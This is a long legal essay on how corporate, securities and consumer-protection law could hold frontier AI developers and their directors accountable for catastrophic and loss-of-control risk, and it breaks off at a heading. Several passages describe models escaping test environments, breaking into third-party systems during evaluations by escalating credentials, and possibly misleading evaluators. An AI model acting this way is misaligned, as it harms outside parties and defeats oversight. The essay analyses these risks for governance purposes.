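Suppose Pellworth's head of security tells the board in April that a model has twice broken out of its test environment and reached outside computers. The directors ask for a containment plan, fund it and schedule monthly reports. If the model escapes again in July, the directors are probably safe from a *Caremark* claim, because they tried in good faith and the law does not require them to succeed. If they had instead heard the April report and let testing continue unchanged, a shareholder could argue that they knowingly ignored a red flag. If nobody had told them because Pellworth had no procedure for reporting escapes to the board, the case would look more like Blue Bell.

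The head of security could also be a defendant. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) notes that *McDonald's* (2023) extended oversight duties to officers within their own areas. An officer who learned of the escapes and kept them from the board would be an obvious target for a lawsuit.

A court might not treat loss of control like contaminated food. *Marchand v. Barnhill's Impact on the Duty of Oversight*, a law review note, identifies two new factors in the Blue Bell decision: whether the company depends on a single product and whether it is heavily regulated. Many frontier developers sell little besides their models, but they are far less regulated than food and aircraft makers. Delaware judges also distinguish legal risk from business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery rejected a *Caremark* claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored the dangers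 of subprime mortgages, because it did not want to hold directors liable for misjudging a market. An escape that only crashes one of Pellworth's own servers might count as business risk, but one into someone else's network may break computer-intrusion law, which would make the claim much stronger. If OpenAI shareholders sued over the Hugging Face attack, much would depend on what the directors had heard about the earlier escapes.

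According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), a board must at least know where AI systems operate in the company's handling of risk and why they matter. It doesn't need to understand how a model works. But oversight depends on honest reports, and the system being tested might corrupt them. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) warns that a self-improving system could misrepresent its abilities, influence its evaluators or change faster than any review can follow. Directors deceived by a model would have a good defense, because they could not have consciously ignored a warning they never received.

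### Suing on the company's behalf

An oversight claim belongs to the company, because the company suffered the loss. A shareholder can bring the claim on the company's behalf through a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholder has to ask the board first or show that asking would be futile. Showing futility in the Boeing case meant pleading that the defendants faced "a substantial likelihood of liability", according to JD Supra's *Boeing’s Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

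The plaintiff needs specific facts before getting any discovery. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law helps by letting shareholders inspect the company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) cites the Boeing settlement as proof of how valuable an inspection request can be.

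Delaware narrowed that right in March 2025 with S.B. 21. A shareholder must now describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and can usually get only formal documents, such as minutes and board materials. Shareholders can usually get emails and chat messages only if the company failed to keep the formal records or they make an unusually strong showing of need. At Pellworth, a shareholder could still get the April presentation about the escapes, which might be enough to show that the directors knew about them. The shareholder probably couldn't get the engineers' messages from that week, or any email in which a director asked to keep the subject out of the minutes.

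S.B. 21 also made it easier for companies to protect deals in which insiders have a conflict of interest, by having a committee of disinterested directors approve them. This matters for a merger or a financing with a friendly investor, but it should matter much less for an oversight claim, which usually concerns something the board failed to do.

Few *Caremark* claims reach trial. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers over users' privacy went to trial on July 16, 2025, and the defendants settled on the second day. In an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yehonatan Shiman says it was perhaps the first *Caremark* claim involving a director of a public company to reach trial.

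There seems to be no public record from 2025 or 2026 of a shareholder suing a frontier developer's directors over loss of control or catastrophic risk, or making a books-and-records request on those subjects. Such requests usually begin as private letters, so one could have been made without becoming public. Musk's case against OpenAI is not an example, because he sued as a donor rather than as a shareholder.

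### What a public benefit corporation's directors must balance

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to increase its long-term value for shareholders, and may help other people only as a means to that end. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public.

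A public benefit charter gives directors room to turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor the AP interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), used Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. Gadinis said the public benefit charter is meant to avoid this situation.

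The Court of Chancery confirmed the point on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a student lender short of cash, had accepted money from two existing lenders whose combined stake could rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders complained that MPower's directors had not found the best price. Greco and Guarnera (2026) report in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that the court rejected the usual rule that directors selling control must get the highest price reasonably available, because that rule conflicts with the balancing duty. A developer's board could rely on that reasoning if it refused to sell to a richer but more reckless rival.

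But the same statute makes the balancing duty very hard to enforce. A director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The MPower directors won on this provision without having to show they had struck the right balance. If Pellworth were a public benefit corporation, its board could give safety a little weight and profit a great deal, and a court would almost certainly accept that. A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

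### Who could afford to sue

Outsiders whose interests the directors must consider cannot sue over how the directors balance those interests. Section 365 states that the public benefit does not give directors a duty to outsiders. Only shareholders can enforce the balancing requirement, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative suits, but the current text also applies the minimum to "any other type of action."

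For a private company as large as a frontier developer, the minimum excludes almost everyone. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in June 2026, and 2% of that is about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft hold enough, and a few other large investors might. Hardly any employee or ordinary fund could qualify unless OpenAI's shares were listed.

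On November 19, 2026, Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). Two percent of that would be $30 billion, but the $2 million alternative now applies. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so about 20,600 shares would have been enough to meet it. A pension fund could buy that many in a morning. A thousand people with $2,000 each, or a group of long-serving employees worried about safety, could pool their shares.

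An ordinary *Caremark* suit has no such minimum shareholding, because it does not enforce the balancing requirement. Someone who owned a single Anthropic share when the directors ignored a red flag, and still owns it, could in principle bring one. That shareholder would have to prove bad faith, but would not have to argue about how the directors should weigh humanity's interests against profit.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

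Because outsiders cannot enforce the balance, Anthropic has tried to influence who does the balancing. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. The Trust owns one share of a special class, Class T. The share pays nothing, but it lets the Trust elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

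The trustees can choose directors who might stop a model's release and remove directors who won't, but they do not make release decisions themselves. The board's role in these decisions is unclear. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had not seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus that would send such a decision to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee. The charter that applied before the listing also gave the Trust advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

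Public shareholders have little power over any of this. Anthropic's seven founders control another special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. That share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The Trust's share has no expiration date.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. A member of the public cannot, even though the Trust exists for the public's benefit. The agreement was not public when loops wrote in early October 2026.

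Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a failsafe that lets sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The charter that loops read required the Trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock, so any provision for bypassing the trustees had to be in the unpublished agreement. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the October filing that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees sided with them. If that is right, the Trust protects the mission well against outside investors but much less well against the people who run Anthropic.

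### OpenAI Group's charter

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission. This rule is stricter than anything in the public benefit statute, and no court has decided how the two interact. An investor might argue that a charter cannot remove the balancing that section 365 requires. OpenAI could answer that its investors bought their shares on those terms.

The OpenAI Foundation is best placed to enforce the rule, because it appoints and removes the company's directors and owns enough stock to sue. Other investors who sued would be complaining that the directors had given too much weight to the investors' own financial interests. The attorneys general can act under the restructuring terms, which also prevent any change to the mission without the Foundation's consent.

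OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees because it can halt a release, but it doesn't make the routine decisions. Stokel-Walker describes a process in which an internal advisory group assesses each model, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. To halt a release, the committee would have to overrule that decision.

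In September 2026 the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to fill the second Foundation-only seat, which the attorneys general had required the Foundation to fill by late October. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors serving on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

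### Whom the duties protect

The main objection to using corporate law against AI danger is that directors' duties protect the company and its owners. In the Boeing case, for example, the crashes killed 346 people, but the money from the shareholders' settlement went to Boeing. The victims' families had to bring their own claims.

The usual reply is that directors who protect the company will protect everyone else, because a catastrophe would also be terrible for the company that caused it. This argument holds for moderate harms. A developer that leaks customers' data or breaks into another firm's network may lose contracts and pay large damages, so its shareholders have good reason to want better containment.

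Directors' concern for the company's value does not protect the public when the potential harm is much larger than the company. Suppose Pellworth is worth $20 billion, and a risky release would add $1 billion to its value but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. Shareholders can lose at most what their shares are worth, so the risk of disaster costs them about $200 million on average, less than the $1 billion they gain. The average cost to everyone, including outsiders, is $100 billion. A director who looked only at Pellworth's value would approve the release, and the business judgment rule would protect that decision.

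Many shareholders own shares across the whole economy through index funds and would lose heavily if one company severely damaged the others. One such investor, James McRitchie, sued Meta's directors, arguing that they should consider how the company's conduct affected shareholders' other investments. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2024. Directors of an ordinary corporation owe their duty to shareholders as owners of that company, and may ignore damage to the shareholders' other holdings.

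Lawbreaking is a better basis for the reply, because Delaware directors may not knowingly cause their company to break the law, even if the fine would be smaller than the gain. Robert Rhee, also writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists this as a form of bad faith separate from failed oversight. The rule comes from a case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose mine exploded in 2010 and killed 29 workers. If Pellworth's directors knew that their tests kept breaking into other people's computers and chose to continue because the fines were affordable, they could not use the business judgment rule as a defense. But the rule against knowing lawbreaking would not stop them from doing something dangerous but legal, such as training a more capable model before anyone knew how to contain it.

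## Securities law and what investors are told about AI danger

A company may break securities law if it misdescribes the danger of a legal training run to people buying its shares, even if its board breached no duty to the company by approving the run. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices share sales, can sue over such statements. Investors can sue too, usually through lawyers who take part of any money recovered.

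### Fraud in any sale of shares

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements of material fact, and misleading half-truths, in connection with buying or selling a security. It covers private share sales as well as trading on an exchange. In 2018 the SEC used it against Theranos, a blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million without listing its shares. The rule therefore applies whenever OpenAI sells stock to a fund.

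An investor who sues under the rule has to prove that the defendant made a materially false or misleading statement in connection with a share sale, and either meant to deceive or was severely reckless. The investor also has to prove that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss. Since 1995, private plaintiffs have had to plead facts that strongly suggest an intent to deceive, normally before they get any discovery, as in a claim against directors.

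Companies can usually stay silent without breaking securities law. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements just by leaving something out; the omission must make something it did say misleading. For example, if the invented developer Pellworth cancelled an outside laboratory's test and a month later told a fund that the laboratory tests every model before release, the fund would have a strong claim. The claim would be weak if Pellworth had said nothing to the fund about testing, however much the test mattered.

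### A misleading prospectus

The law is much stricter when a company first offers shares to the public. The company must file a registration statement on Form S-1, which includes the prospectus for investors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that SEC rules required or that was needed to avoid misleading readers. They don't have to prove intent to deceive, and usually don't have to prove that they read the statement.

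Once a court finds such a falsehood or omission, the company has almost no defense except that something else caused its shares to fall. Its directors and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Banks therefore have good reason to ask a developer's engineers difficult questions before the sale.

Anthropic's registration statement took effect on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic 2026, pricing announcement), and the company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic 2026, closing notice). Section 11 caps recovery at the offering price, so Anthropic's theoretical maximum liability is about $93.5 billion. Damages normally depend on how far the shares have fallen below what the investor paid, so hardly anyone has damages to claim while the shares trade above $83. If the shares fell to $60 because investors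 learned that Anthropic had concealed an escape, the loss would be $23 a share, or up to about $26 billion in total.

Section 11 plaintiffs face two other obstacles. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court required them to trace their shares to the registration statement, which becomes difficult once employees and early investors sell unregistered shares into the same market. They also cannot sue more than three years after the offering, so it would be too late to sue over a falsehood in Anthropic's prospectus that came to light in 2030.

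### Materiality, puffery and predictions

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to assess an event that may never happen by weighing its probability against its magnitude. Pellworth's 1% chance of a ruinous disaster is an expected loss to its shareholders of 1% of the company's value, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that is material. The far larger harm to everyone else counts only where it would hurt the company through lawsuits or lost business.

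Opinions about extinction are harder to classify. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, though he thought the risk from current models was low. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company responded by pointing to its testing for dangerous capabilities and its safety policy. Anthropic probably did not have to put Hubinger's number in its prospectus. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a company's sincere opinion does not become misleading just because some of its employees disagree. An opinion can mislead if it implies a factual basis the company doesn't have, for instance if the company calls a model safe without having tested it.

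Courts also dismiss claims over puffery, meaning praise too vague for an investor to rely on. "We take safety seriously" is almost certainly puffery. But a broad safety boast can be actionable when the company knows a specific fact that contradicts it. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing announced that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although an internal safety review had already found a problem with its flight-control system. In 2022 Boeing paid the SEC $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million, without admitting the findings. The SEC used a provision that requires only negligence. The Boeing case is probably the best precedent for a case over an AI developer's statements about safety.

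A 1995 statute shields predictions and other forward-looking statements from private suits if the company attaches meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. The statute doesn't cover initial public offerings or companies that don't yet file public reports. It therefore doesn't protect the predictions in Anthropic's prospectus or any that OpenAI makes to private investors, though judges apply a similar, older doctrine of their own. Now that Anthropic is listed, its later predictions can qualify for the statute's protection.

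Safety policies are hard to fit into these categories. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs how the company handles catastrophic risks, describes itself as a "voluntary framework". Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. If the company openly replaced a version, an investor who bought shares because of a promise in it would have trouble calling that promise false. A statement that the company ran a particular test last month is much easier to check, and a false one would carry much more legal risk.

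### Risks that have already happened

A warning can mislead when it describes a past event as a possibility. In 2018 Google discovered a bug that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit revived a shareholder suit over those reports in 2021, and Alphabet later settled it for $350 million. In 2023 the same court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the firm Cambridge Analytica already had. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, then dropped the case in November 2024 without ruling. Some other appeals courts are more forgiving because they read risk factors as statements only about the future. But most frontier developers are in California, where the Ninth Circuit's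 view applies.

This matters for loss of control because models have already escaped. An OpenAI prospectus that warned only that its models "could" break into outside systems would be an obvious target for a lawsuit after the Hugging Face attack. Someone who bought OpenAI shares privately in early July 2026, before the company disclosed the attack, has a harder case, because they would need to identify something OpenAI had told them about containment that the undisclosed events made misleading.

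### What the developers have told investors

Anthropic has traded on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT since November 19, 2026. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI in February, went public in June and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google and Meta develop their models inside companies that have been public for years. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent the SEC a confidential draft filing in June. Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* adds that OpenAI had not decided when to list and announced the filing because it expected a leak. OpenAI still appears to be private, with no public prospectus.

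Anthropic's S-1 is the fullest account of AI danger that a developer has given investors. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share the concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes more specific warnings from the filing. Autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so misaligned behavior there could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

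*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing also disclosed past incidents in which four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, a model found a password, used it to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic reported no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

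Anthropic admitted that competition could work against its safety commitments. It said that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also warned investors about litigation, including its dispute with the Pentagon, which labeled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow all lawful military uses of its models. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic said the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends.

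Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's offering. But warnings protect the company that issues them, so its lawyers have little reason to leave any out. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and still thought it downplayed the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. By contrast, The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that talk of extinction used to have no downside for Anthropic and even helped its brand, whereas a prospectus exposes it to liability. The break-ins are probably better evidence of candor than the extinction warning, since only a company whose models had really broken into other people's systems would have that to report, while a cautious lawyer might add extinction to any AI company's list.

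A developer inside a larger company may have less to disclose, because materiality depends on the whole business. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite services, so a security failure that would have been material to xAI alone could be immaterial to SpaceX, at least until it leads to a large lawsuit or a government ban.

### What the SEC and shareholders have done

In March 2024, the SEC brought its first cases over "AI washing", meaning false or inflated claims about using AI, against two investment advisers, and both settled. Delphia, which had claimed to feed its clients' data into an AI system that picked investments, paid $225,000. Global Predictions, which had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000.

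Later cases followed the same pattern. In January 2025 the SEC settled, without a penalty, with Presto Automation, which sold voice software for drive-through restaurants and had exaggerated how well it worked without people. In April the agency sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. According to the SEC and federal prosecutors, Saniger had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were doing it by hand. In February 2025 the SEC also set up a unit for cyber and emerging technologies, whose priorities included fraud involving AI.

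The agency pulled back elsewhere too. In November 2025 it dropped its case against the software company SolarWinds, which it had sued in 2023, partly over a statement about security practices on the company's website. A judge had dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the claim over the web page proceed, even though the page was written for customers. That reasoning would help an investor base a claim on Pellworth's posted safety policy. In September 2025 the SEC also decided that it would not delay a company's offering on the grounds that the company's charter sends investors' claims to arbitration. Such a clause can replace one class action with thousands of claims too small to be worth bringing.

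Private suits have had mixed results. Investors brought a class action against GigaCloud, which runs an online furniture marketplace, over the company's claims that it used AI in its logistics. In January 2025 a federal judge in New York let the Section 11 claims go forward but dismissed the fraud claims because the plaintiffs had not shown an intent to deceive. Without evidence of intent, then, investors can have a claim over a statement in a prospectus but not over the same statement in a later press release. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a complaint by Tesla shareholders over the company's claims about how safe and effective its self-driving software was.

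The Tesla suit was at least partly about safety, but it concerned cars on the road. No SEC case or shareholder class action seems to have accused a frontier developer of misleading investors about loss of control or catastrophic risk. The SEC's AI cases have mostly been against companies that overstate what their AI can do. The elements of fraud would be the same for a developer that hid a dangerous capability, but investors might not lose money until something went wrong.

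### Employees who report to the SEC

Employees are the most likely to know that a safety claim is false. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what the government collects if their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone, including a private company, to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation. A company's contract can break this rule even if the company never enforces the contract. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required employees to give up whistleblower awards.

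In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had used agreements of this kind. They alleged that staff had to waive whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that non-disparagement terms had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. In May, after press reports that former employees risked losing vested shares if they criticized the company, OpenAI had promised not to take those shares away.

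Senator Chuck Grassley pressed OpenAI for its agreements and in May 2025 introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. The published complaint and the earlier reporting may have changed more at OpenAI than a fine like Monolith's would have.

Protection against retaliation depends on whom the employee tells. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* (2018) that the statute behind the SEC's award program protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, but mainly at public companies. Anthropic is now publicly listed, so a researcher there who reports a misleading safety claim to a manager has better federal protection than an OpenAI researcher who does the same.

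Both laws require a reasonable belief that someone is breaking the law. A Pellworth engineer who tells the SEC that the company is training a model it cannot contain has a securities complaint only if Pellworth has told investors something different. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it is an AI-specific law.

### A danger honestly described

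Securities law punishes concealment, so it does not stop a developer from creating a danger that it describes accurately. Pellworth could write in a prospectus that it had cancelled its biological weapons test to beat a rival, that the model might help someone make such a weapon, and that it would sell the model anyway. If these statements were true and complete, investors would have no claim under Section 11.

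Anthropic's offering came close to showing this in practice. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. The document offering the shares also warned of existential risk. The SEC let the registration take effect 23 days after the public filing, but this did not mean that it endorsed the plan. The prospectus cover states that no regulator "has approved or disapproved of these securities". If the SEC finds a registration statement misleading, it can issue a stop order that blocks share sales under it. That could deprive a developer of money, but the developer could correct the document and carry on training.

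Most of the people exposed to the danger also don't get the warning. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposed a second prospectus about risks to the public. Even that would not let the public opt out of the risks they face, as investors can by not buying shares.

In theory, honest disclosure restrains a company by lowering its share price. Anthropic's experience gives little support for this. It priced its shares above the expected range, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and they opened 34% above that price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors may think that catastrophe is unlikely. But the risk of extinction might also never affect a share price, because an investor gains nothing by avoiding Anthropic's stock if every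 other investment becomes worthless on the same day. The risk of a break-in that drives away Anthropic's customers could affect the price, because investors can avoid that loss by holding something else.

Investors did not punish caution either. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was delaying the training of its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The shares rose on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026) and, after some turbulent days, reached a record on December 3 (dpa-AFX, *AKTIE IM FOKUS*, 2026). Two weeks of trading in a newly listed stock can't prove much, but they weaken the argument that public shareholders will inevitably force a developer to hurry. If the shares had fallen, investors might have asked whether Anthropic was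 already planning the delay when its prospectus took effect, twelve days before the announcement.

Disclosure probably has more effect on insurers and on later lawsuits. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", has the capacity to cover. An insurer that reads this can raise its price, demand better controls or exclude the risk. An injured person's lawyer can quote the filing as the company's own admission. After October 2026, Anthropic could hardly argue in a negligence case that nobody foresaw a model breaking into a stranger's network. The plaintiff would still have to prove that Anthropic was careless and that this caused the injury.

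The same pages could matter in a suit over directors' duty of oversight. A majority of a company's directors must sign its registration statement, so most of Anthropic's board signed a document that describes the break-ins. If its models do it again, those directors will have trouble claiming they didn't know it could happen.

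## Consumer protection law and claims that AI is safe

Consumer law protects chatbot users as customers. Most of them own no shares in the company that makes the chatbot, so its prospectus does little to protect them. Consumer law covers false claims that a product is safe and, less certainly, the sale of a dangerous product when the company made no claims about it. In June 2026 Florida used consumer law to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In September the state asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

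### Deception and unfairness

A claim is deceptive only if it is both misleading and material. The FTC presumes that an express claim about a product is material, and it does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. If Pellworth, the invented developer, says that an outside laboratory tests every model, the FTC would generally not need to show that the claim mattered to customers.

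A company also needs evidence before it makes a claim. Since a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, the FTC has held that an objective claim about a product implies that the company has a reasonable basis for it. A developer that called a chatbot safe for teenagers without testing it would be deceiving customers even if no teenager was harmed. This amounts to a weak duty to test, since it applies only to companies that make safety claims.

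The FTC's unfairness test requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC adopted the test in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress wrote it into the FTC Act in 1994. Under the statement, an injury can be substantial if it does a little harm to many people or raises "a significant risk of concrete harm", but not if the harm is "merely speculative". Lawyers would probably spend much of their time arguing over whether loss of control of AI is a significant risk or a speculative one.

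State statutes mostly follow the federal model, with local differences. In its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office cites two tests for unfairness under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The first is the FTC's. The second, an older one, covers a practice that goes against settled public policy and is immoral, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. The older test helps the state because it doesn't require a court to weigh a chatbot's benefits against its harms. But Florida's statute requires judges to give great weight to federal interpretations, and the FTC stopped treating immorality as a separate ground in 1980, so a Florida judge may well insist on that comparison.

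Florida law also forbids unconscionable practices, generally those in which the customer had no meaningful choice and the terms were unreasonably one-sided. The state argues that ChatGPT's take-it-or-leave-it terms meet this standard, especially for children.

### When a safety document counts as a representation

A company can deceive customers through statements outside its advertisements, such as a safety framework on its website, an interview with its chief executive, or a model report, the developer's published account of a new model's abilities and test results.

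In 2024 Texas's attorney general used consumer law to challenge an AI company's advertised error rate. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarized patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without a fine, agreeing among other things to explain in its advertising how it defined and calculated such figures. Developers publish similar measurements when they report how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

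Regulators judge a claim from the viewpoint of its intended audience. If a claim appears only deep in a long model report, a developer could reasonably reply that ordinary customers never read it. But a hospital or bank choosing a model may read the report closely, and the defense also fails once the marketing department puts the report's conclusion on the home page.

Frameworks raise another difficulty because they mostly promise future conduct. Breaking a promise isn't automatically deceptive, so the enforcer has to show that the company never meant to keep it, or that the company abandoned it but kept publishing it. Abandonment is usually easier to prove, because the enforcer needs only the date the company dropped the promise and a later date when the promise was still published. Pellworth, for example, cancelled its test in March and left the policy up afterwards.

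### Florida's complaint

Florida filed its suit against OpenAI on June 1, 2026, in Highlands County. Four of its ten counts fall under the consumer statute: unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive practices, and collecting children's data without parental consent. The others are negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*), the state had also opened a criminal investigation that spring, after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

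In the deception count, Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT is safe, can handle complex tasks, has human characteristics and goes through adequate safety testing. It also accuses the company of failing to warn about the dangers. The statements it quotes range from quite specific, such as "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", to vague, such as OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission".

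Most of the evidence concerns harm to individual users and people near them. The complaint describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations in which ChatGPT helped him plan his death. It also describes lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings and a man who became convinced by ChatGPT that he had broken modern cryptography. Families have sued separately over some of the deaths.

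The passages on testing matter more for dangerous AI development. Florida alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, and moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before Google's release. It also alleges that OpenAI spent one week on testing that should have taken months, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. One employee recalled that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on catastrophic risks, required experts and outside auditors to evaluate high-risk systems extensively.

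This evidence suits deception law because a judge can compare a written policy with the timeline of events. But OpenAI can argue that the requirements for high-risk systems never applied, because it rated GPT-4o as medium risk.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke a promise about research. According to the complaint, Altman pledged in 2022 that a team working on AI that might turn against humanity would get 20% of the company's computing power, but the team got 1% to 2%, and one researcher said most of it was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". OpenAI's public promise was narrower. When it announced the team in July 2023, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. As the company bought more chips, that fixed amount became a smaller share of the total. A better-documented problem for OpenAI is that it dissolved the team less than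 a year after the announcement. Even so, Florida would have to show that the pledge was material to consumers, and few people can have chosen a chatbot because of it.

Florida relies heavily on press reports, particularly a *New Yorker* article from April 2026. That is normal at this stage because the state had no discovery from OpenAI in this case when it filed. It would need testimony or documents to prove the same allegations at trial.

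### Suing Sam Altman personally

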